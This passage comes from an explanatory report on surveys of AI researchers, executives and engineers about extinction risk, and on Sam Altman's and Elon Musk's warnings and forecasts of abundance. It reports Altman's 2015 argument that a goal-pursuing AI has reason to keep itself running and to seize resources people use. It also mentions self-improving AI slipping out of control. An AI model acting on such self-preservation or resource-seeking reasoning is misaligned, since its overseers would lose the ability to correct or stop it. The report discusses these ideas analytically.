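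Most researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77 per cent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers mentioned by Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

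That 3 per cent is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening some decades from now and still worry more about harm she can already see. But it does mean that an executive who talks mainly about extinction has different priorities from most of the field, even if he thinks extinction is about as likely as they do.

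In 2023, 55 per cent of the researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Since 58 per cent put the chance of the worst outcome at 5 per cent or more, some evidently think that the risk is real but that most people worry about it for the wrong reasons.

### Industry, academia and the frontier labs

In 2023, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimates, 5 per cent on the extinction questions and 5 per cent for the worst of the five outcomes. Industry researchers might have given higher estimates than academics if talk of extinction were mainly a sales pitch, or lower ones if their salaries led them to underestimate the danger. They were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, giving it a median of 12.75 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among academics.

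This comparison is less informative than it looks, because "industry" includes any company whose staff publish research. Grace and her colleagues checked public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee. Staff at frontier labs are probably even scarcer in the 2024 sample, because their companies have published less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

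Other surveys have the same gap. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from two of the same conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, and their work was cited less. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, but only 9 reported working at a frontier AI company. Surveys therefore provide a good deal of evidence about AI researchers in general but very little about the people who build the most capable models.

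For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical than frontier lab staff that it would lead to explosive growth.

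That disagreement matters for extinction estimates. People who expect AI to improve gradually can expect problems to be noticed and fixed along the way, while those who expect AI systems to improve each other rapidly, possibly in secret inside a company, will expect much less time for correction. The interviewees' two most common concerns were progress "behind closed doors" and concentration of power.

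The interviews can't show which group is right. Lab staff may know more, because they work with models that outsiders haven't seen. They may also have joined because they already expected explosive growth, or come to expect it because their colleagues do. The sample is small, and one of the interviewers, Krueger, was not neutral, since he had proposed the extinction statement two years earlier.

Researchers in the larger surveys were divided on the same point. AI Impacts gave them the argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20 per cent within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80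 per cent within thirty years.

### Experts, the public and the technology of the century

The Pew Research Center compared AI experts with the American public in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of the experts, but only 17 per cent of US adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The experts' answer fits the AI Impacts results, in which most researchers were net optimists. However, a researcher who expects large benefits and a 10 per cent chance of disaster would presumably answer "positive" to Pew's question, and the result would not show the expected risk.

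The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, collects forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The questions are specific enough for the institute to check the forecasts' accuracy later, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article.

Asked how AI will rank among historic technologies, the panel's median expert predicted that by 2040 it would be comparable to a "technology of the century", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports. That prediction is much closer to the executives' view than to the idea that AI is a passing fashion, but it falls short of Hassabis's comparison with fire, and arguably of the industrial revolution. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expected far less progress than the heads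 of the leading AI labs.

The public expected even less progress in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10 per cent. Together with Pew's result, this suggests that ordinary Americans expect less progress and less benefit from AI than the experts do.

A median can hide wide disagreement among experts. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous, very hard mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance, and another quarter gave 30 per cent.

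The institute also corrected its account of one result. It had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" progress best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as the scenario's probability. It restored the original wording after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, recorded in the comments to *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share and the probability can differ widely. An expert who was sure that 23 out of 100 panellists would choose the rapid scenario, and the other 77 a slower one, might think the rapid scenario had almost no chance of being the best description.

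### Are worried researchers more likely to respond?

Most people invited to take the AI Impacts surveys did not respond, which is the most obvious objection to the results. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the surveys would exaggerate the field's concern. Such self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent on almost the same question about extinction and disempowerment, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the kind of person who chooses to attend, though the wording and the date also differed slightly.

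Grace defends the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that 15 per cent is a normal response rate for a survey of this size, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a response rate of only 4 per cent. About 95 per cent of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, and their median estimate was also 5 per cent.

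A modest response bias could change the median. In 2023, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave the worst of the five outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. If these researchers were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only half of the field, and the true median could fall below 5 per cent. Even with such a bias, a large group of researchers is worried. About 1,560 respondents gave 5 per cent or more, so even if every researcher who didn't answer put the risk at zero, the group would be over 8 per cent of everyone AI Impacts reached.

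Response bias could also have made the estimate of extinction risk too low. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave a higher median probability of extinction, 10 per cent.

### Who paid for the surveys?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that someone slanted the results.

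It is less convincing about the choice of topic, because a funder worried about extinction will tend to support people who think extinction is worth asking about, even if everyone behaves honestly. The best protection against this is that outsiders can check the work. Grace and her colleagues registered their analysis in advance, published the anonymous answers and have kept almost all of the questions the same since 2016. The 2023 results have also passed peer review, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

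### Do people mean 5 per cent when they say it?

Few people have practice with very small probabilities, so someone might write "5 per cent" just to mean that a disaster is extremely unlikely. In a study by Karger and colleagues (2023), one group of college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in" some number. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. The same shift would turn an estimate of 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million.

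Grace replies that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other small risks, give similar or somewhat higher estimates. This makes it unlikely that the 5 per cent is just clumsy rounding. A blank followed by a percentage sign could still push people towards ordinary-sized percentages, but a list of freak accidents may push them towards tiny ones, and nobody knows which answer is closer to what they believe.

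Grace also concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, because the questions cover permanent disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes as well. Some respondents' comments suggest that extinction is the smaller part. News reports that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of "human extinction" therefore overstate the result, which is closer to an estimate of existential catastrophe.

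### How good are researchers at forecasting?

The timing questions give the strongest reason for doubt. AI Impacts asked some people when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when they could do every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close. In 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why the gap is so large. A smaller change to the question also had a big effect. People asked for the probability by a given year put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while people asked for the year at a given probability put it 17 years away.

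The forecasts also change between surveys. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that researchers in the later surveys expected 15 of the 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey to take longer than respondents in 2016 had expected. Then, between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier.

Émile Torres, a critic of the extinction debate then at Case Western Reserve University, said that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", according to BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. The article also cites 2012 research that found AI experts predicted no better than the public over the long term.

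Grace largely accepts this, and describes the numbers as rough estimates. She gives two reasons to collect them anyway. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false, whether or not the worriers are right. She also argues that governments have to guess about the future of AI, since even a decision to leave it alone rests on a guess. The second argument is weaker, because it doesn't show that AI researchers' guesses are better than anyone else's. Researchers know how the systems work, but the chance of extinction also depends on how companies, governments and armies would behave, which they have no special knowledge of.

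## Polls of company chiefs and engineers

Chief executives know a good deal about how companies behave, though most know less than AI researchers about how the technology works. The best-known poll of them comes from the Yale CEO Summit of June 2023, held online two weeks after the extinction statement. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale management professor who runs the summit, gave CNN the results. According to CNN's report, Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, 119 chief executives responded, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Most ran companies that use AI but don't develop it. Altman also attended, according to the blog post *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), but CNN did not list him among the respondents.

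| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Could AI destroy humanity? | In five years 8%, in ten years 34%, never 58% |
| Is the potential catastrophe overstated? | Yes 42%, no 58% |
| Is the potential opportunity overstated? | Yes 13%, no 87% |
| Where will AI have the most transformative impact? | Healthcare 48%, professional services and IT 35%, media and digital 11% |

### What the Yale answers mean

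The headline figure of 42 per cent combines the people who answered five years with those who answered ten. It can't be compared with the researchers' median of 5 per cent, because it is a share of respondents rather than a probability. People could answer that AI "could" destroy humanity whether they thought the chance was very low or very high, just as they could sign the extinction statement with either view.

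"Never" is a more definite answer, and the executives look much more confident of it than researchers. Of the executives, 58 per cent said never. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 25 per cent of researchers in its 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome no chance at all. Part of the gap may come from the available answers. CNN did not publish the exact wording, but the three answers add up to 100 per cent, so an executive who feared a disaster in 2050 apparently had no suitable option. CNN also reported "never" together with "not worried", so some executives may have chosen it just because they weren't worried.

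The respondents were those who attended the summit and chose to answer. Attendance was by invitation only, as Taylor (2023) notes in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, say that 200 chief executives attended, which suggests that about 80 did not answer. The 42 per cent amounts to about 50 people. Tsipursky, in *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential to Destroy Humanity*, describes them as "nearly half of the top business leaders" and places the event in the "hallowed halls" of Yale, although it was held online.

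Al-Sibai, in *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade*, found it ironic that 42 per cent had also called the risk overblown. But if everyone answered both questions, the overlap between the two groups could be anything from nobody to the whole 42 per cent. At least 16 per cent of respondents must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was *not* overstated, because 58 per cent said never and only 42 per cent said overstated. Those answers are consistent if they were thinking of a smaller catastrophe, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks.

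Accounts of the second question conflict, which leaves some doubt about CNN's "overstated" figure. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports that 42 per cent said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58 per cent said it couldn't. That would reverse the meaning of CNN's figures and make the second question almost a repeat of the first. CNN's version is more likely to be right, since it matches the form of the question about opportunity and CNN got the results from Sonnenfeld.

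The result about opportunity is firmer, because both publications report it the same way. Only 13 per cent called the opportunity overstated. Even if all of them also said AI could destroy humanity, at least 29 per cent of respondents said it could and did not call the opportunity overstated. That is about two-thirds of the worried group. High hopes and some fear of extinction therefore went together, as they did among researchers, though "not overstated" is a weaker claim than Altman's or Amodei's forecasts of abundance.

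Sonnenfeld seems to have drawn different lessons for different audiences. He told CNN that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". A week later he and Steven Tian, his research director, urged readers to move beyond both "optimistic hype" and "alarmist fatalism" about AI. Their article focused on how companies were using AI. When they asked executives what AI had the greatest potential to transform in their own business, 31 per cent named customer service and 25 per cent staffing.

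### Sonnenfeld's five types of executive

Sonnenfeld told CNN that business leaders fall into five camps on AI, which were "all talking past each other, with righteous indignation":

- "curious creators" believe that people should do whatever they can do, and he compared them to Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb
- "euphoric true believers" see only the good in technology
- "commercial profiteers" are racing to make money from AI without understanding it
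- alarmist activists want a crackdown
- advocates of global governance also want a crackdown of sorts

This is one observer's impression, and he gave no figures for the size of each camp. The labels also mix beliefs, motives and remedies, so one person can fit several. In 2023 Altman was building the technology, selling it and calling for an international inspection body, which would put him in at least three camps. No camp clearly fits an executive who is fairly hopeful and somewhat worried, although the poll suggests that many people at the summit felt that way.

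### Executive surveys since 2023

No later Yale poll is known to repeat the extinction question. The 2024 summit was largely about using AI. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) describes a robot that makes tortilla chips for the restaurant chain Chipotle and modelling that helped the grocer Kroger halve its checkout times.

*Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) reports that 60 per cent of the executives polled at the June 2025 summit did not think hype had led to overinvestment in AI, while the other 40 per cent were concerned and expected a correction soon. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, told the summit that "AGI is just not close". In September 2025, 62 per cent of another group of executives polled by Yale said they did not plan to invest more in American manufacturing and infrastructure,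 according to *Behind closed doors, a majority of CEOs admit they won't boost U.S* (Ma, 2025).

Other organisations ask executives whether AI is transforming business, usually their own companies. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and regions between February and April 2026. Nearly seven in ten said AI had begun to transform the core of their business, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). KPMG, an audit and consulting firm, surveyed 400 chief executives that October. About four in five expected AI to change business models, but only 9 per cent said it had been transformational so far, according to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026).

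The wording probably explains much of the difference, since a company can begin a transformation long before anyone would call the results transformational. IBM and KPMG also sell AI services to companies like those they survey, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though KPMG's 9 per cent figure does little to promote those services.

IBM's survey also provides a rare check on executives' forecasts. In 2024, 49 per cent expected AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026. A year later only 15 per cent expected this, and in 2026 only 10 per cent said it was happening. More than half were still mainly piloting and experimenting. These executives were badly wrong about their own companies only two years ahead, which is a reason to give little weight to what a similar group thinks AI could do to humanity within ten years. They expected too much from AI too soon, but that doesn't mean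 they also exaggerate its dangers.

Executives have become more worried about AI as a business risk. In January 2026 The Conference Board's *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* (2026) reported that 38 per cent of US chief executives expected AI to harm their companies that year. The worldwide figure was 30 per cent, higher than for political polarisation or climate events. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reported that in early February 60 per cent of 142 chief executives named AI or new technology as a top concern. It ranked first for the first time since the Conference Board began asking about AI in 2024.

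This fear differs from the one in the Yale poll. Investors had become so nervous that an AI announcement by a former karaoke company that had moved into trucking could lower share prices, and a chief executive could worry about that without worrying about human extinction. The same executives' overall confidence rose into positive territory. Between 2023 and 2026, the published poll questions shifted from whether AI might destroy humanity to whether it would be profitable, so they can't show whether executives' fear of extinction rose or fell.

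### Do AI engineers put the odds at 10 to 20 per cent?

I could not find any survey of AI engineers that supports the common claim that they see a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction.

The number matches Geoffrey Hinton's personal estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Musk and Amodei have given figures in or near that range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" is a loose term, so they may not all mean the same outcome.

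The "engineers" may come from a popular comparison. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Campaigners turned this into a question: would you board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 per cent risk of a crash? Someone could easily have combined those engineers with Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent, though this is a guess.

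The aeroplane comparison is misleading. The blog post *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* criticises it, objecting to the survey's low response rate and noting that 20 per cent of respondents gave at least even odds to an extremely good outcome. Aircraft engineers can draw on test results and accident records for a machine that exists, whereas the researchers were guessing about future systems that nobody had designed. Most of them had no part in building the leading models of the day.

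A real survey of AI engineers produced a much higher figure. In September 2023 Amplify Partners, which invests in young technology companies, surveyed 841 people who worked with AI. They included software engineers, data scientists and founders, and many built products on top of other companies' models. Techopedia's *AI Engineers Think There is a 40% Chance AI Kills Humanity* reports that their average estimate of p(doom) was about 40 per cent. Most gave a figure between 1 and 50 per cent, while 12 per cent saw no chance of doom and fewer than 1 per cent were certain of it.

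Amplify did not define p(doom) or specify a time period, so the headline about killing humanity goes beyond what people were asked. If the 40 per cent is a mean, the respondents who saw any chance of doom must have averaged about 45 per cent, far above the 16 per cent mean among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed that autumn. Engineers may have been more pessimistic than researchers, but some may have been thinking of job losses or social upheaval, and some may have answered jokingly because the term is slang. Amplify concluded that there was "no consensus".

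The survey has continued. *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) covered 500 respondents, and *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) covered 1,048. The 2025 report dealt mainly with job titles, uses of AI and how engineers test their systems.

### The missing poll of frontier lab staff

There seems to be no published poll of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind about extinction. The closest substitute is an internal survey from April 2023 at Conjecture, the small lab whose head, Connor Leahy, signed the pause letter. According to Techopedia, Conjecture's staff put the chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI at 70 per cent, and from advanced AI in general, including misuse, at 80 per cent. Only 23 people answered, and Conjecture probably attracts people who already think the danger is great, because it specialises in AI safety.

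Without a poll, outsiders rely on individual accounts. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", TechSpot reported. He also said that senior employees were more concerned, that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt locked in a race, and that many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" them. Coxon was well placed to know what his own colleagues thought, but less so for OpenAI's staff. More than 1,300 lab employees had signed that July's letter about tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). That count does not show how many people saw the letter and declined to sign.

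In a good poll, an outside organisation would draw a random sample from staff lists and keep the answers from employers. It would ask staff for separate probabilities of literal extinction and lasting disempowerment, by 2030 and by 2100. The 2030 question would test Coxon's claim about the end of the decade. The poll would also ask how likely it is that anyone builds superintelligence by each date, and what the risk is if someone does. A matching question about extremely good outcomes would show how many staff expect both.

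To test Coxon's other claims, the poll would have to record each person's employer and seniority, and ask whether they would want their company to slow down alone, only if its rivals did, or not at all. The sample need not be large. If 20 per cent of staff at one lab and 40 per cent at another put the risk at one in ten or more, polling about 80 randomly chosen people from each would have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The poll could also ask people to guess their colleagues' answers, which would show whether employees keep quiet about fears that most of them share.

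Reaching employees would be the main difficulty, since the companies control the staff lists. Many employees also own shares, and might play down the danger if they feared that leaked answers could hurt the share price. A lab could run the poll itself, but outsiders would then have to trust it to publish an embarrassing result.

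## Sam Altman and Elon Musk: early warnings and later forecasts of abundance

Altman and Musk both warned about AI before they co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, and both now run companies whose value depends on AI. Their essays, interviews and emails cover more than a decade, long enough to test the accusation that AI executives stopped warning people once they had products to sell.

### Before OpenAI

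In August 2014 Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to "summoning the demon". *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, lists him beside Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates to show that prominent people were worried.

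Musk also gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers working on the problem, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Two of the few other groups in the field each had an annual budget of about $1 million.

Altman was head of Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, when he published the essay *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. In it, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

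Altman argued that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. Programs often optimise the goals programmers give them in ways nobody predicted. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, including those that people are using, and a system pursuing any goal has a reason to keep itself running. He compared the danger to washing our hands, which we do because we don't want bacteria in the way, not because we bear them ill will.

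Altman wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive superhuman AI. He gave no probability or date, because software that improves itself might progress slowly for years and then very fast. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that such AI would be dangerous and then dismiss it as impossible or far away. In a second post, which the LessWrong page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts* reproduces, he called for government regulation.

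By June, Altman was already combining the two forecasts, at least as a joke. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quotes him telling a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

### Why they founded OpenAI

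Emails released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show why Altman decided to build AI despite fearing it. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first, and he suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

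In public they gave a slightly different reason, telling the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection was to spread AI widely. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which Musk said, "We want AI to be widespread." According to Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman wanted AI that empowered individuals and feared "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

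Slate Star Codex used a thought experiment to object to distributing AI widely. Suppose nuclear weapons were as easy to build as a Model T, and a small mistake in assembly would blow up a hemisphere. Sending instructions to every household would prevent any one country from monopolising the bomb, but everyone would be dead within a week. Wide distribution protects people from a tyrant who controls AI, but not from AI that nobody controls, which was the danger Altman had described ten months earlier.

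The founders wanted to spread the power of AI, but they soon quarrelled over who would hold it. In 2017 they discussed adding a for-profit company to raise more money, and Musk sought control of it. In September, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other co-founders, wrote to him that they had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that his terms could let him become the dictator. Musk answered that they should either go off on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

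Altman's account matches that 2017 email. In an April 2026 blog post, shortly before Musk's lawsuit went to trial, he said he was proud to have refused Musk "the unilateral control he wanted over OpenAI", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. As a defendant, Altman had an obvious interest in that version. The email is better evidence because its writers were not expecting a lawsuit.

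### Altman's 2021 plan for sharing the gains

In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT, Altman published *Moore's Law for Everything*, his most detailed forecast of abundance and the only one that includes a worked-out payment. It warns that as software takes over more work, power will shift from labour to capital, and that without new policies "most people will end up worse off than they are today". The essay does not mention human extinction.

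Altman thought people could become better off either by getting more money or by paying lower prices. He expected AI to lower prices, because wages make up much of the cost of most goods. If robots build a house from local materials with solar power, the house costs little more than renting the robots, which is cheap if other robots made them. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years, and the essay's title, "Moore's Law for Everything", extends it to housing, education, food and clothing.

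To raise people's incomes he proposed an American Equity Fund with two sources of money:

- companies above a certain size would hand over 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, in shares
- owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value every year, in dollars

Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal yearly payment, partly in shares and partly in cash. Altman favored shares over a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad, and because citizens who own shares want companies to do well. He would have banned people from selling or borrowing against future payments, so that nobody could lose their stake permanently.

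He worked out the payment a decade ahead as follows:

1. US companies were worth about $50 trillion, and he assumed this would double to $100 trillion.
2. Private land was worth about $30 trillion, and he assumed this would double to $60 trillion, for a total of $160 trillion.
3. He assumed that the new tax would lower these values by 15 per cent, to $136 trillion.
4. A 2.5 per cent tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
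5. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each, which Altman gave as "about $13,500".

Around $8,500 of this would come from companies and $5,100 from land. The total was slightly more than the official 2021 US poverty line of $12,880 for a person living alone.

### What happens to the payment if the assumptions fail

Doubling in ten years means growth of 7.2 per cent a year. Altman said company values had grown this fast on average over the past century, but admitted that his assumed growth rate for land was higher than the historical rate. The table changes some of his assumptions but keeps the 2.5 per cent tax rate and the 250 million adults.

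| Assumption | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|
| As Altman calculated it | $13,600 |
| Companies double in value, land stays flat | $11,050 |
| Both grow by 3.5% a year, about half his rate | $9,600 |
| Neither grows | $6,800 |
| Both double, but the tax lowers values by a third | $10,700 |
| Neither grows, and the tax lowers values by a third | $5,300 |
| Both double, but consumer prices rise 2.5% a year | $10,600 in 2021 money |
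| An AI boom makes both four times as valuable | $27,200 |

The 15 per cent fall is the weakest assumption. Suppose a piece of land earns its owner 5 per cent of its price each year. If a yearly tax then takes 2.5 per cent of the price, a buyer who still wants to keep 5 per cent needs the land to earn 7.5 per cent of what they pay, so the price drops by a third. For the price to drop by only 15 per cent, the land would have to earn about 14 per cent a year, far more than land or shares usually do. Prices would fall less if investors accepted lower returns, and they might have to, since the tax would cover most of what they could invest in.

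The timing is also inconsistent. To soften the transition, Altman wanted the full rate to apply only after the economy had grown by 50 per cent. He noted that the most recent 50 per cent increase, up to 2019, had taken 13 years. At that pace the full payment would arrive three years later than he calculated, and at 2 per cent growth it would take about twenty years. Altman expected AI to make growth "extremely rapid", which would solve the problem, but he presented $13,500 as what people would get even if AI did not speed up growth.

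His vision depends much more on falling prices than on the fund. If everything became half as expensive every two years, prices after ten years would be one thirty-second of what they were, and $13,500 would buy what once cost $432,000. Even the smallest payment in the table would then make people rich, but the largest would be a modest income if prices didn't fall.

Land is an exception because robots can't make more of it. Altman put housing on his list of things that would get cheaper, but he also assumed that land would double in value. His example of a cheap house is built "on land you already own". A renter in an expensive city could end up handing most of the payment to the landlord.

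GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* records a webinar in which Altman discussed the plan with William Gale, a tax expert. The host observed that technologists and policy experts don't share a vocabulary, and that AGI means "adjusted gross income" to people who work on US taxes.

OpenAI returned to a weaker form of the idea in April 2026, when it proposed a national public wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens, according to Fortune (2026). In the same document, OpenAI recommended a four-day week without a pay cut and incentives for companies to retrain workers. That June, Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reported that companies would donate the shares, and that industry sources guessed the stake would be 1 to 5 per cent.

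A stake of 1 to 5 per cent in a $1 trillion company would be worth $10 billion to $50 billion, or $40 to $200 per adult in capital, not yearly income. Under Altman's 2021 plan, companies would have handed over 5 per cent in two years and continued to contribute after that. Shareholders who never bought or sold would have kept 78 per cent of their original stake after ten years and about half after 27. Senator Bernie Sanders's rival bill is closer in spirit to Altman's plan because it is compulsory.

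### What Altman told the Senate

Altman's bluntest warning after 2015 came in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched. According to Bove (2023), he said that if AI goes badly, "it's lights-out for all of us".

On 16 May he testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his own sentence from 2015 about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Jobs weren't the subject of the 2015 essay, but Altman answered about jobs. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it would automate some jobs entirely, and that future jobs would be much better.

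Gary Marcus, testifying beside Altman, told the senators that employment wasn't Altman's worst fear, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal gave Altman another chance to respond. Altman's answer was still general but went further: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) reported.

Altman accepted a convenient misreading of his essay and dropped it when someone objected, but he said nothing false. He also asked the senators for regulation, so he was not telling them that all was well.

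Altman wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks". This is compatible with the 2015 essay, because ChatGPT wasn't superhuman. He also gave the senators reasons to trust OpenAI, saying that a nonprofit controlled it and that binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

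### The essays of 2024 and 2025

Altman's later essays largely drop the language of extinction. In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away, and that the story would "not be an entirely positive" one. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported that the dangers he named were disruption to jobs, wars over scarce computing power and AI that only the rich could afford. The last two involve shortages, and the remedy for a shortage of computing power is to build more of it, which OpenAI also needed. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) complained that he didn't even bother to counter people's fears about AI.

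"Three Observations", from February 2025 and published on Altman's blog (2025), makes an economic case for spending more:

- A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore takes a constant multiple of the resources, for example ten times as much.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
- The value of each step up in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon.

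The case for investing depends on the third point, because the first implies that each improvement will cost far more than the one before. Altman gave no figures for the third point, but he supported the second by citing a roughly 150-fold drop in price between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

He was less confident about sharing the gains. He wrote that the balance between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and suggested a "compute budget". Unlike the 2021 payment, this would give everyone on Earth a quantity of AI to use instead of money. He also thought that making AI as cheap as possible might achieve much of the same result. That policy would not require OpenAI to pay any tax.

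Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) begins by claiming that humanity is "past the event horizon", meaning that there is no turning back. Altman predicted systems with novel insights in 2026, robots that work in the real world perhaps in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He described existing tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In 2015 he had feared that such self-improvement could make things get out of control very quickly, but he now saw it mainly as a reason to expect faster science.

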